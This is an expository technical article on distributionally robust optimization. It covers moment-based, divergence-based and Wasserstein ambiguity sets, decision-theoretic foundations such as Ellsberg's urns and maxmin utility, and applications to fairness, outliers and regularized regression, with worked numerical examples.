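| 0.10 | Scarf | 247.7 | 975.2 | 960.2 |

At a unit cost of 2, the two orders are almost equally good by either measure, so the shop gains little by following Scarf's rule, except that it would budget for 680 rather than 716. At a unit cost of 0.10, running out is by far the more expensive mistake, so the result depends on how often demand is extremely high, and the mean and variance give little information about that. Scarf's order is then much larger. It earns about 7 less if demand is normal and raises the guarantee by about 8.

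Das and colleagues also show that Scarf's order is optimal for one demand distribution that does not depend on the price or cost. This distribution is a form of Student's *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, and its variance is infinite. Someone who follows Scarf's rule therefore orders as if very high demand were far more common than under a normal distribution.

### Sets defined by moments

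Scarf's set is a moment ambiguity set, which contains every distribution under which the averages of chosen quantities, such as *d* and *d*², equal given values or lie in a given range.

Although these sets contain infinitely many distributions, *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that with *T* moment conditions, distributions on at most *T* + 1 points come as close to the worst case as desired. A quadratic function can also bound the worst case. For every value of *d*, the parabola (*d* − 85)²/150 is at least as large as the unmet demand max(*d* − 122.5, 0). Its average is (900 + 15²)/150 = 7.5 for every distribution in Scarf's set, so the expected unmet demand cannot exceed 7.5. With many uncertain quantities, a solver can look for a quadratic function that gives the same kind of bound. Conditions on third or higher moments generally make the problem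 NP-hard.

In practice, the shop has to estimate the mean and variance too. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed a set in 2010 that allows for this. For a list of uncertain quantities *Z* with estimated mean *μ̂* and estimated covariance matrix *Σ̂*, it contains every distribution *P* that satisfies

$$(\mathbb{E}_P[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbb{E}_P[Z]-\hat\mu) \le \gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\big] \preceq \gamma_2 \hat\Sigma$$

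The first condition keeps the mean inside an ellipsoid around its estimate, and the second limits the spread in every direction. If the shop chooses γ₁ = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.2, the mean can be anywhere from 97 to 103 and the average squared deviation from 100 can be up to 1,080. The best order falls only from 122.5 to about 121.5, but the guarantee falls from 680 to about 645.

Delage and Ye showed how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ from a number of independent samples so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. If the set does contain it, the true expected profit is at least the guaranteed one, which removes the optimizer's curse. But according to *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026), DRO models typically still disappoint on average, although they do better than models that trust the estimated distribution.

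*A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (2021) cites a proof that, with large amounts of data, a broad class of methods that includes DRO cannot achieve a higher expected reward on new data than plain optimization on the recorded data. The reason to use DRO is that its decisions are less sensitive to errors in the distribution.

The main weakness of moment sets is that very different distributions can have the same moments. Suppose demand for another product follows an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 100, so small values are common and large ones rare. The product costs 5.10 and sells for 10. An owner who knew the distribution would order 67 units and earn about 147 on average.

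Under Scarf's rule, the owner orders nothing, because the 49% margin is just below the 50% threshold. The set contains a distribution in which demand is zero half the time and 200 otherwise, and every unit ordered would then lose 0.10 on average. The owner may have ten thousand days of records with no day of zero demand, but the rule uses them only to calculate the mean and variance. More data makes those two numbers more precise but doesn't remove the implausible distribution from the set.

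When the probabilities are unknown, researchers can build a set of all the distributions close to the distribution of the recorded data, either by reweighting the records (divergence balls) or by moving them (Wasserstein balls). Planners can shrink the radius of these sets towards zero as data accumulate.

### Ellsberg's urns

The calculations so far assume that it is sensible to optimize the worst expectation. The best-known argument that it might be comes from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another contains 100 red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins 100 if the colour matches.

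Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they have to name. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the first urn for red implies that the probability of red in the second urn is below 1/2, preferring it for blue implies the same for blue, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. The preference does make sense if people judge each bet by its worst-case expectation. If a person thinks the probability of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour there is worth 40 in the worst case, compared with 50 for the first urn.

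In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this into a theory called maxmin expected utility. They considered options that yield a lottery with known odds in each state of the world, and asked what follows if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Some of the axioms are standard: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

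Under the standard theory's independence axiom, someone who prefers option *f* to option *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* and any third option to the same mixture of *g* and that option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's important change was to require this only when the third option gives the same lottery in every state. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which someone who is indifferent between *f* and *g* must find an equal mixture of them at least as good as either. In the second urn, for example, an equal mixture of the bets on red and blue gives a 50% chance of winning whichever ball comes out.

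They proved that a person satisfies the axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* and a set *C* of probability distributions such that the person ranks each option *f* by

$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

This is the DRO objective with gains in place of losses. However, the shop can't use the theorem to decide which distributions to put in its ambiguity set, because *C* summarizes how a person chooses and may not match the distributions that the records support.

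Kuhn and colleagues also cite experiments in which people and rhesus macaques avoid unknown odds, and brain-imaging studies of how people process them. This evidence shows that aversion to unknown odds is common, but it doesn't establish whether the aversion is wise.

### Is one prior enough?

Bayesians hold that a rational person should express all uncertainty as a single probability distribution, called a prior, and update it as evidence arrives. Someone who knows nothing about the second urn would then put the probability of red at 1/2 and be indifferent between the urns. Howard Raiffa defended this view in 1961 by pointing out that a person can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name. The chance of winning from the second urn is then 1/2, whatever it contains.

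Raiffa's argument works if the person judges the whole plan before the toss. After the coin lands, they hold a bet on one colour in the second urn, which is worth 40 again if they re-evaluate it then. A defender of maxmin can reply that they should stick to the plan, but that raises a harder problem.

Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a player who names red or black wins 100 if the ball is yellow or the named colour. Naming black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, while naming red may win with probability as low as 1/3, so a maxmin player plans to name black. Now suppose the player learns, before naming a colour, that the ball is not yellow. If all 60 unknown balls are black, the probability of red is 1/3, and if none are, the probability of black is 0. Red now has the better worst case,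 so the player switches. A player who foresees this would pay up to 33 not to receive the information.

This is a serious objection, similar to Savage's complaint that minimizing the largest loss can make evidence worthless. One reply is to commit to the plan, which is natural when the whole decision is made at once, as with Scarf's order. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider offered another, which allows only sets of distributions for which plans and later choices always agree. In this example, the smallest such set that contains the original one lets the probability of red range from 1/9 to 1, even though the player knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

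Bayesian updating also corrects the optimizer's curse directly, as Smith and Winkler recommend. Suppose the true values of the manager's three projects come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Updating then halves every estimate. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20, and the project behind it is worth 0.60 on average, so the halved estimate is correct on average and the manager does not need to plan for the worst case.

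The correction depends on an accurate prior. If the manager assumed a standard deviation of 3 for the true values, updating would keep 90% of each estimate, and most of the disappointment would remain. A firm with hundreds of comparable past projects can estimate that standard deviation from its records. A manager facing a new kind of project has to guess it, and can either pick one value or compute the worst result over a range.

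## What does reweighting the data protect against?

A planner with *n* records can keep the recorded outcomes and change only their probabilities. The empirical distribution, *P̂ₙ*, gives each record a probability of 1/*n*. A reweighted distribution *P* gives record *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ instead, which changes its weight by a factor of *np*ᵢ. A φ-divergence measures how far the new weights are from equal:

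$$D_\phi(P\,\|\,\hat P_n) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(np_i)$$

Here φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so equal weights have a divergence of zero. A divergence ball contains every reweighting whose divergence is at most the radius *r*. Aharon Ben-Tal, Dick den Hertog and others introduced such sets in 2013 to exclude the implausible distributions that moment sets allow, according to Kuhn and colleagues. Reweighting cannot, for example, add a day of zero demand if the shop never recorded one.

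### Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(*t*) = *t* log *t*. Finding the worst weights directly means choosing *n* numbers, but the dual problem has only one unknown, γ:

$$\max_{P:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma r+\gamma\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\gamma}\Big)\Big\}$$

Because the logarithm is concave, the last term is at least the expected loss under *P* minus γ times the divergence of *P*, for any weights. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound for every γ, and the best γ makes it exact. The worst weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/γ), which is called exponential tilting. Each extra unit of loss multiplies a record's weight by exp(1/γ).

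The chi-square divergence uses φ(*t*) = (*t* − 1)². Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive its worst case in a few lines. Let *m* be the average recorded loss, and let *u*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − 1/*n* be the change in each weight. The changes add up to zero, so the extra expected loss is the sum of *u*ᵢ(ℓᵢ − *m*). The ball limits the sum of the squared changes to *r*/*n*. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the extra loss is then at most √(*r*·Var), where Var is the variance of the recorded losses. Changes proportional to ℓᵢ − *m* reach this limit, so

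$$\max_{P:\,D_{\chi^2}\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;=\; m+\sqrt{r\cdot\mathrm{Var}}$$

as long as none of the resulting weights is negative. (Duchi and Namkoong halve the divergence and write its limit as ρ/*n*, so *r* here equals their 2ρ/*n*.)

Suppose a decision had losses of 0, 1, 2 and 9 in four recorded cases. The mean is 3 and the variance is 12.5. With a chi-square radius of 0.1, the worst expected loss is 3 + √1.25, or about 4.12. The table gives the weights that produce this worst case, along with a row for a KL ball of about the same size. The KL ball's radius is 0.05 because, for small changes in the weights, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence. The last row uses a third kind of set, which the next subsection explains.

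| Set | Weight on loss 0 | Weight on loss 1 | Weight on loss 2 | Weight on loss 9 | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 3.00 |
| Chi-square, *r* = 0.1 | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.228 | 0.384 | 4.12 |
| KL, *r* = 0.05 | 0.186 | 0.202 | 0.220 | 0.392 | 4.17 |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.50 |

At a chi-square radius of about 1.39, the weight on the loss of 0 falls to zero, and beyond that the square-root formula overstates the worst case. At a radius of 3 it gives 9.12, although no recorded loss exceeds 9. A more general dual covers every radius:

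$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \max(\ell_i-\eta,0)^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}$$

Records with losses below the best threshold η get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how far their losses exceed η.

### A cap on the weights

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss in the worst α share of cases. It also equals the largest expected loss over all reweightings of the *n* records that give no record a weight above 1/(α*n*). The worst reweighting puts as much weight as this cap allows on the largest loss, then on the next largest, until the weights add up to 1. With four records and α = 0.5, the cap is 0.5, so the worst expected loss is the average of the two largest losses, 9 and 2.

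If a group makes up a share α of the records, its own distribution gives each member a weight of 1/(α*n*), which is the cap. Members of larger groups get less weight. The set therefore contains the distribution of every group with a share of at least α. No such group has an average loss above the CVaR, even if nobody knows which records belong to it.

CVaR belongs to a family that researchers in finance call coherent risk measures. These turn an uncertain loss into a single number and satisfy four conditions:

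- A loss that is at least as large in every case has at least as much risk.
- Adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- Multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Any worst expectation over a set of distributions satisfies all four. The last one holds because the worst expectation of the combined loss uses one distribution for both losses, while each loss alone can have its own worst distribution. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) and Delbaen (2002) proved the converse, that under a further continuity condition every coherent risk measure is a worst expectation over some set of distributions, so a manager who adopts such a measure also adopts an ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues describe this result as a direct link between DRO and risk measures.

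Some familiar risk measures fall outside the family. Value at risk at the 5% level is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most 5%. A loan that loses 1 with probability 4% has a value at risk of 0. Two such independent loans together lose at least 1 with probability 7.84%, so their joint value at risk is 1, which violates the fourth condition. The mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation can violate the first condition. It gave the impossible figure of 9.12 for the four recorded losses, which is more risk than it assigns to a certain loss of 9.

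### Confidence bounds and variance

The radius can protect against sampling error or against a change in the population. A planner who expects the future to resemble the past needs only the first kind of protection and can shrink the radius as records accumulate. If the planner expects the population itself to change, the radius must stay fixed however many records there are.

For the first purpose, *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) shows how to choose the radius. With a chi-square radius of 2.71/*n*, the lowest worst-case expected loss is an upper confidence bound on the lowest true average loss that any decision can achieve. The probability that the bound holds approaches 95% as *n* grows. Since 2.71 is 1.645², the bound is roughly the recorded mean plus 1.645 standard errors. With 1,000 records, the radius is 0.0027. The result also covers dependent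 records if the dependence fades quickly over time.

The chi-square ball also changes which decision looks best. A decision that always loses 3.5 has a worse recorded average than the one that lost 0, 1, 2 and 9, which averaged 3. But the steady decision's worst expected loss is still 3.5, while the other's is 4.12, so the robust planner chooses the steady one. Statisticians call this variance regularization because the objective penalizes losses that vary widely.

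Adding the penalty directly to the average usually makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum that is not the best one. The worst expected loss is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for bounded losses and a suitable ρ, the true average loss of the robust decision is very unlikely to exceed the minimized worst-case value by more than a term of order ρ/*n*. Guarantees for ordinary averages typically have an error of order 1/√*n*, which shrinks much more slowly.

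They also construct a problem in which ERM does much worse than the robust decision. The best decision always has zero loss, but when *n* is at least 20, ERM's true average loss is at least 1/√*n* with a probability of at least 8.8%. The robust decision's true average loss is at most 45 log(*n*)/*n* with a probability of at least 1 − 4/*n*. This upper limit falls below 1/√*n* only when *n* is above roughly 330,000, so these bounds don't show that the robust decision does better on smaller samples.

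In more standard problems with a lot of data, robust training does slightly worse than plain optimization. Duchi and Namkoong find that it generally biases the solution without reducing its variance, although the bias vanishes in linear regression when the model is correct and the noise is normal. This agrees with the earlier result that DRO cannot beat plain optimization on average once data are plentiful. In their classification experiments, robust training improved performance on rare classes and slightly worsened it on common ones.

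### Outcomes nobody recorded

If a ball around the empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the data, every distribution in it uses only recorded outcomes. Duchi and colleagues point out that balls based on the Wasserstein distance also contain distributions with other outcomes.

If the warehouse owner's records show one flood in 30 seasons, a chi-square radius of about 0.86 lets the flood's probability rise to 0.2, and a radius of about 6.8 lets it rise to 0.5, where the barrier becomes as good as sandbags. If the records show no flood, no radius gives a flood any probability. The confidence bound doesn't remove this weakness, because its coverage only approaches 95% as records accumulate. If all 30 seasons were dry, the recorded losses don't vary, so the upper bound equals the recorded average, even if the true probability of a flood is 0.03. At that probability, there is about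 a 40% chance of recording no flood in 30 seasons.

Reweighting therefore helps when the dangerous cases are already in the data but make up too small a share of it. Minority users of a product are often underrepresented in this way.

### Minorities without labels

A speech recognizer trained on the average loss can work badly for speakers with an uncommon accent, because they contribute little to the average. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when such users leave and the company retrains the system on data from those who stay.

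In one of their examples, half the users have the value −1 and half have the value 1. The system predicts one number θ for everybody, and each user's loss is the squared difference from θ. Minimizing the average loss gives θ = 0, which gives both groups the same loss. But if the group at 1 becomes slightly larger by chance, θ moves towards 1. That group's loss falls, more of its members stay, and the other group loses members faster. With a retention rate of exp(−loss), any small imbalance grows until the system serves only one group.

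Hashimoto and colleagues minimize the worst expected loss over a chi-square ball instead of the average loss. They prove that a ball of radius (1/α − 1)² covers every group, where α is a lower limit on the smallest group's share. If α is 20%, that radius is 16, but 4 would be enough, because the chi-square divergence between a group with share α and the whole population is at most 1/α − 1. They also show that no group shrinks below α if the worst expected loss stays low enough in each round, though they concede that this condition is hard to verify.

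In a simulation with two groups that need different linear classifiers, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs under ERM but stayed at about 80% under DRO. A second experiment used autocomplete systems built from 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, retyped tweets with these systems and gave 1,000 survey responses. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share of users willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85. Scores for the Standard American English tweets fell slightly.

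This is reasonable evidence that reweighting changes how useful a system is to a minority. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker, because the researchers simulated later rounds from the survey answers instead of observing whether real users left. The workers' comments also suggested that they valued slang completions more than common words, a preference the training loss did not measure.

The guarantee can also hold when training focuses little on the minority. If a fifth of the recordings have high losses because of background noise that affects everyone, the worst-case weights go to those noisy recordings. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from those that have suffered historical bias.

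### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem with reweighting in classification. The error rate counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0, so the worst-case reweighting gives every mistake the same extra weight. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary one.

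Suppose classifier A is wrong for every member of a 10% minority and right for everyone else, while classifier B is wrong for 11% of each group. With a chi-square radius of 0.1, A's worst-case error rate is 0.10 + √(0.1 × 0.09), or about 19.5%, and B's is about 20.9%. A is therefore better by the robust criterion, even though it is wrong for the entire minority. No radius reverses the order, although at very large radii both worst-case error rates reach 100% and the classifiers tie.

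In practice, developers train on a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Hu and colleagues prove two results for this case:

- With the true training distribution and a model that can represent any function, the robust objective has a solution that predicts the same label as the best ordinary classifier for every input. This holds for the most common classification losses.
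- With limited data and any differentiable model that outputs a single number, every solution of robust training also satisfies the conditions for a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, meaning one that reacts more strongly to large errors.

The first result depends on a very flexible model, so it does not contradict the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues. Their linear classifier could not fit both groups perfectly and had to trade one off against the other. A steeper loss changes that trade-off, but a flexible model has less need to make one, so reweighting has less effect. For regression, where developers often use the same loss in training and testing, Hu and colleagues accept that the steeper loss may provide real robustness.

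They attribute the problem to an adversary that can reweight each example separately, and propose restricting it. The developer sorts the training data into categories, such as class labels, subtypes, or collection sites. They assume that the proportions of the categories may change but the distribution of examples within each category stays the same. The adversary can then raise the weight of a whole category but cannot pick out its hardest examples. With the minority as a category, classifier B now beats A at a radius of 0.1, because B's error rate is 11% in both groups and stays at 11% however the groups are reweighted.

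Hu and colleagues compared the approaches on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. These are three of the 12 comparisons, with error rates in percent:

| Dataset and categories | Measure | ERM | Reweighting examples | Reweighting categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by class | Ordinary error | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| Adult, by class | Worst error over category shifts | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
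| Letter, by subtype | Ordinary error | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 |
| Letter, by subtype | Worst error over category shifts | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST, by subtype | Ordinary error | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| MNIST, by subtype | Worst error over category shifts | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Reweighting categories gave a lower worst error than ERM in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other, but it also raised the ordinary error in 11 of the 12. Reweighting examples gave a higher average ordinary error than ERM in all 12, though some of the differences were tiny. The test favoured the category method because it used the same categories and radius as training. A developer who chooses the wrong categories gets no such protection. The method also requires category labels, which Hashimoto and colleagues had tried to do without.

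### Mislabeled data

A high loss can mean that a case is rare and important, or that someone entered the wrong label. Reweighting gives more weight to both. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels and a good model has its highest losses on them. Under ERM, they get 1% of the total weight. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the 50 examples with the highest losses get all the weight, so the 10 errors get 20%. Training then pushes the model towards reproducing the errors.

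Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, report that this also happens on real data. They applied DRO to large datasets in which the test population is a subpopulation of the training population, and found that it performed poorly and was very unstable. They identified outliers as one direct cause. Their remedy, as *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes it, discards the worst-fitting examples at each training step and applies the robust objective to the rest. It improved both performance and stability in their experiments. In the four-record example, discarding the loss of 9 leaves a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/3, so the worst expected loss at a radius of 0.1 falls from 4.12 to 1.26.

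Robust statistics assumes that some records are corrupt, so it commonly discards the worst-fitting data. Its goal is nearly the opposite of DRO's. Kuhn and colleagues note that optimizing for the best distribution in an ambiguity set, instead of the worst, reproduces many of the estimators used in robust statistics. Zhai and colleagues combine the two approaches by being optimistic about a small share of the data and pessimistic about the rest.

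Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers, and Zhai and colleagues present their method as one that does both. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) disputes this, pointing out that Zhai and colleagues' algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

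If a developer tries to remove errors by discarding the worst-fitting 5% of examples, the filter will also remove a genuine minority that makes up 3% of the data and has the highest losses. To tell the minority from the errors, the developer needs information besides the loss, such as a second check of the labels or a record of which group each example came from.

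## What does moving the data protect against?

If all 30 of the warehouse owner's recorded seasons were dry, reweighting them cannot give a flood any probability. But suppose the owner also recorded the river's highest level each season. The river floods at 4 metres, and the three highest levels on record are 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1 metres. Any of those three seasons could have flooded if it had been slightly wetter. An ambiguity set can allow for this if it lets the recorded outcomes move.

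### The cost of moving probability

A distribution can be pictured as piles of sand along a line, with one pile at each possible outcome and more sand where the probability is higher. Turning one distribution into another means carrying sand from the old piles to the new ones, and each load costs its weight times the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to do this:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(Z,Z')\big]$$

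Here π is a transport plan, which specifies how much probability moves from each point under *Q* to each point under *P*, and *d* is the cost of moving one unit of probability between two points.

Each of the owner's 30 records has weight 1/30. Raising the three highest levels to 4 metres moves the distribution a distance of (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9)/30 = 0.06 metres. The resulting distribution has a 10% chance of a flood, yet it is only 0.06 metres from records that contain no flood.

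A Wasserstein ball of radius *r* contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance *r* of the empirical distribution *P̂ₙ*. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler ball around *P̂ₙ* never contains it, however large the radius. A Wasserstein ball does contain continuous distributions, so it can serve as a confidence set for the true one.

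This protection requires the modeler to say which outcomes are close to each other. Reweighting doesn't require this, because it treats outcomes as labels with no distances between them. If the owner recorded both the river level and the rainfall, they would have to decide how many millimetres of rain are equivalent to a metre of river level.

The choice of distance also determines which changes fit within a small radius. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data and lies at a distance of 20 from everyone else. Doubling its share by moving data shifts 10% of the probability a distance of 20, which requires a radius of 2, and a ball that large also lets every record move by 2 in any direction. A chi-square ball includes the same change at a radius of 0.11. Moving the data therefore suits measurement errors and cases close to the observed ones, while reweighting suits groups in the wrong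 proportions.

### A price for each unit of distance

Computing a Wasserstein distance can itself be intractable, and Kuhn and colleagues describe early methods that needed global optimization to find the worst distribution in a ball. Duality avoids both difficulties:

$$\max_{P:\,W(P,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)\big]\Big\}$$

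λ is the adversary's penalty per unit of distance moved. For any distribution in the ball, the expected loss equals the expected penalized loss (the loss minus the penalty) plus the expected penalty. The expected penalized loss is at most the average of the inner maxima, because the *i*th maximum is the largest penalized loss the adversary can reach from record *i*. The expected penalty is at most λ*r*. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound for every λ, and minimizing over λ gives the tightest one.

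The bound is exact because the adversary moves the data less as the penalty on movement rises. If the best moves at some penalty use exactly the budget *r*, both inequalities become equalities. Sometimes the amount used jumps from below *r* to above it at a single penalty. At that penalty, the smaller and larger moves are equally good for the adversary, so it can split each record's probability between them and use exactly *r*.

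For the river, let the loss be 1 in a flood and 0 otherwise, and let the radius be 0.06. With a penalty of 1/0.9 per metre moved, raising the three highest levels to 4 metres gives net losses of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For any lower level, the penalty would be at least as large as the increase in loss. The bound is 0.06/0.9 + 1/30 = 0.1, which matches the 10% found by moving the records directly. This is well below 0.5, so the owner still buys sandbags.

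### A finite convex program

The dual leaves one maximization per record, over possibly infinitely many outcomes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that the loss is the largest of *K* functions that are concave in the outcome, such as linear ones. A variable *s*ᵢ replaces the inner maximum at record *i*, and the objective becomes λ*r* plus the average of the *s*ᵢ. Each of the *K* functions, minus the moving cost, must be at most *s*ᵢ for every outcome *z*. These constraints have the same form as the lorry's weight limit, so the same duality steps reduce them to a finite number.

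Suppose the functions are *a*ₖᵀ*z* + *b*ₖ and the outcomes must satisfy *Cz* ≤ *h*. The result is

$$\min\;\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_i s_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_k+a_k^\top z_i+\gamma_{ik}^\top(h-Cz_i)\le s_i,\quad \|C^\top\gamma_{ik}-a_k\|_*\le\lambda,\quad \gamma_{ik}\ge 0$$

for every record *i* and function *k*. The dual norm ‖*a*‖_* is the largest change in *a*ᵀ*z* that a move of length 1 can produce. If the modeler measures a move by its largest coordinate, or by the sum of its coordinates, this is a linear program. Its size grows with the number of records and functions but does not depend on the radius. When *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ depend linearly on the decision, the solver can choose the decision at the same time.

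Some problems remain hard. If the loss is convex but not made of a few linear pieces, the program may give only a loose upper bound. In some problems with a second decision after the outcome is known, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

### Average loss plus steepness

The program becomes very simple when outcomes can take any value. The terms with *C* and *h* disappear, *s*ᵢ is the recorded loss, and λ only has to be at least as large as the steepest slope. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the general version. For a convex loss with Lipschitz constant *L*, which is the most the loss can change per unit of distance,

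$$\max_{P:\,W(P,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+rL$$

The smallest penalty λ that stops the adversary is *L*, because no move gains more than its penalty when λ is at least *L*. With a smaller λ, the adversary can make an unlimited net gain by moving a record far enough in the steepest direction.

Suppose the records are 1, 2 and 6, the decision is 2, and the loss is the distance from a record to the decision. The losses are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so with a radius of 0.5 the worst expected loss is 1.67 + 0.5 = 2.17. The adversary can reach it by moving the record at 6 to 7.5, which is an average move of 1.5/3 = 0.5 per record and raises that record's loss to 5.5. Moving all three records 0.5 away from the decision gives the same expected loss.

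Sometimes no single distribution is the worst. With one record at 0 and a loss of max(*z* − 1, 0), the adversary can send probability *r*/*D* to a distant point *D*, which makes the average distance moved exactly *r*, the radius of the ball. The expected loss is *r* − *r*/*D*, which approaches *r* as *D* grows but never reaches it. With the loss *z*², the same move gives an expected loss of *rD*, so the worst case is infinite for any positive radius. A ball based on plain distance allows a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. The modeler can limit the possible outcomes or penalize long moves more heavily.

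A common choice is to measure movement by squared distance, so that the radius *r* limits the root-mean-square move. For a squared loss, the worst root-mean-square error is the recorded one plus *r* times the steepness of the error. In the three-record example, a radius of 0.5 raises the root-mean-square error from the recorded 2.38 to a worst case of 2.88, and the average squared loss from 5.67 to 8.30.

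The steepness term also explains why robustness sometimes doesn't change the decision. The distance loss has a slope of 1 for every decision, so the best decision for the three records is 2 at every radius. The best order in the shop's problem is also the same at every radius if the model places no limits on demand. For the product that cost 5.10 and sold for 10, where Scarf's rule gave an order of zero, a Wasserstein ball around ten thousand records gives an order of about 67. Each unit of radius lowers the guaranteed profit by 10. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this may be why plain optimization on the records performs surprisingly well in such problems.

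### Norm penalties in regression and classification

In regression, the decision does change the steepness. Suppose a model predicts a number *y* from features *x* as θᵀ*x*, and its loss is the absolute error |*y* − θᵀ*x*|. If the adversary can move the features but not *y*, the loss changes by at most ‖θ‖_* per unit of distance, so the robust problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-\theta^\top x_i|+r\,\|\theta\|_*$$

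Statisticians have long added such penalties on coefficient size to prevent overfitting. Here the penalty follows from the ambiguity set, and its form depends on how the modeler measures distance. The table shows this for a model with coefficients 3 and −4.

| Measure of a move | Penalty | Value for 3 and −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any feature | Sum of the absolute coefficients (the lasso penalty) | 7 |
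| Straight-line distance | Length of the coefficient vector | 5 |
| Sum of the changes | Largest absolute coefficient | 4 |

The lasso penalty tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. In robust optimization, it corresponds to an adversary that can shift every feature a little as easily as it can shift just one, and such an adversary does the most damage to models that use many features.

Classification works the same way. In logistic regression the label *y* is −1 or 1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−*y*θᵀ*x*)). Its slope in θᵀ*x* never exceeds 1 in absolute value but comes arbitrarily close to it. If the labels are fixed, the worst expected loss is therefore the average loss plus *r*‖θ‖_*. Kuhn and colleagues credit this result to a 2015 paper by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and report that later researchers extended it to many other linear models, including some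 with nonconvex losses.

With squared errors and a squared moving cost, the robust problem is to minimize the root-mean-square error plus *r*‖θ‖_*. If the size of a move is the largest change in any feature, this is the square-root lasso.

These results give the strength of a penalty a concrete meaning. A developer who multiplies the penalty by 0.1 is guarding against distributions in which the records have moved by 0.1 on average. The results also mean that, for a linear model, switching from the penalty to the robust formulation adds no protection.

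### Choosing the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn first choose a radius that makes the ball contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. For *m* uncertain quantities and enough independent records, it is

$$r=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(m,2)}$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants that depend on *m* and on how quickly the distribution's tails shrink. Extreme values must be exponentially rare, and the case *m* = 2 needs a slightly different formula. As with Delage and Ye's moment set, the robust decision's worst expected loss is then an upper bound on its true expected loss with at least the same probability.

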